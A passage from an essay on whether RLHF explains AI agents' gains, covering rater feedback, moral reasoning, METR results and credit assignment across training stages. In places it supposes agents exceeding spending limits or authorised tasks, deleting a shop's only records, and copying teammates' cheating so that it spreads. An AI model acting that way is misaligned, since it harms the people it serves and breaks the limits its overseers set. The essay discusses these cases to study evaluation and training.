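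Raters who see the full record can still mark down the split order, because an agent usually acts by writing text, such as a payment instruction. But the text of an action doesn't always show what it will do. A command to delete a folder looks the same whether the folder holds temporary files or the shop's only copy of its accounts. To judge the command, the rater needs to know what the folder contained, and the agent has to learn from the ratings to check the contents before deleting a folder.

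Lazar's reply to this worry is that current models are good at recognising what matters morally in a situation, and that an agent that can reason about norms could apply them to its actions. In one of his tests, GPT-4 played an assistance robot that sees a woman leave a supermarket with several bags and reach for a small child's hand. It preferred to carry the bags, because a stranger taking the child's hand might upset both the woman and the child. An agent with such moral concepts can follow an instruction to pursue its goal without causing unreasonable harm and to check with someone if it is unsure.

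This is a good reply to the worry that ratings would have to cover every possible action, because a model that understands why the shop has a spending limit doesn't need a separate rating for each way of getting around it. But Lazar lists further requirements for moral behaviour in people, including the motivation to act on moral concepts and the ability to regulate one's own conduct. The knowing-doing gap is a reason to test these separately from understanding, since a model that can work out which button is best but presses another might also describe a spending limit correctly but exceed it.

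Lazar leaves open whether models get this moral skill from human feedback or already have it after pretraining. If a well-prompted model without RLHF recognised the same features of the supermarket scene, RLHF would at most have made models use the skill more often, as the first claim implies.

An agent that works with other agents might also copy their bad behavior. The small Gemma model tended to repeat the most frequent action in its history, even if that action earned little reward. An agent with the same tendency might start to cheat after reading a history full of a teammate's cheating.

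If each cheat gives every honest neighbour a 40% chance of cheating, a cheating agent with three honest neighbours will set off 1.2 further cheats on average. When that average is above 1, cheating can keep spreading until no honest agents are left.

Raters could perhaps teach agents to resist joining in when their teammates cheat, if they saw records of such cases and marked down the agents that joined in. Training on ratings of ordinary conversations gives a model no practice at this.

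Developers can also test a model for such problems before release. If tests show that a finished agent often goes beyond the tasks it was authorised to do, that is evidence that its post-training as a whole didn't teach it to stay within its limits. The tests wouldn't show that RLHF caused the problem, because the model's other training could equally have done so.

### Which stage of training gets the credit

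The agents that do well in these tests have been through pretraining, fine-tuning, training on human ratings and reinforcement learning on tasks, and they also use tools and memory. A rise from 2.5% to 41.3% doesn't tell us which of these helped. Dividing the credit can be hard even with perfect data. Suppose a developer makes four versions of the purchasing agent and measures how many orders each gets completely right:

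| | No environment training | Environment training |
|---|---|---|
| No RLHF | 5% | 20% |
| RLHF | 10% | 40% |

RLHF adds 5 points on its own and 20 points to a model that has had environment training. Its share of the 35 points gained is therefore 5 if it is introduced first and 20 if it is introduced last. Both figures are correct, and they differ because the two kinds of training make each other more effective.

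Something like this may well happen in practice. Reinforcement learning on tasks needs some successes to reward, and an agent that follows instructions will succeed more often. RLHF could therefore contribute a great deal to an agent's final skill without teaching it anything about purchasing. But supervised fine-tuning also teaches models to follow instructions, so a fair comparison would require the versions without RLHF to have supervised fine-tuning too.

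METR also tested models on some tasks that depend on judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations that models designed for them useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the best model's evaluation designs had gone from clearly below METR's bar to borderline above it within a year.

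Agents do best in coding and mathematics, where programs can check the answers. This fits RLVR better than human ratings as the main driver of recent progress, since ratings might be expected to help most where people's judgement is the only available test. The argument isn't conclusive, because judgement tasks may be harder and METR has only a few of them.

The button experiments come closest to a proper comparison, since Schmied and colleagues started from the same models and changed one thing at a time. Reinforcement learning on the buttons' rewards improved play, as did imitating an expert, adding a bonus for untried buttons and forcing the model to try every button. The researchers didn't test RLHF directly by training a version on human ratings of its play. To do so, they could have had raters judge how sensible each press looked, without showing them the later rewards, and counted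 how many buttons the model tried before and after training.
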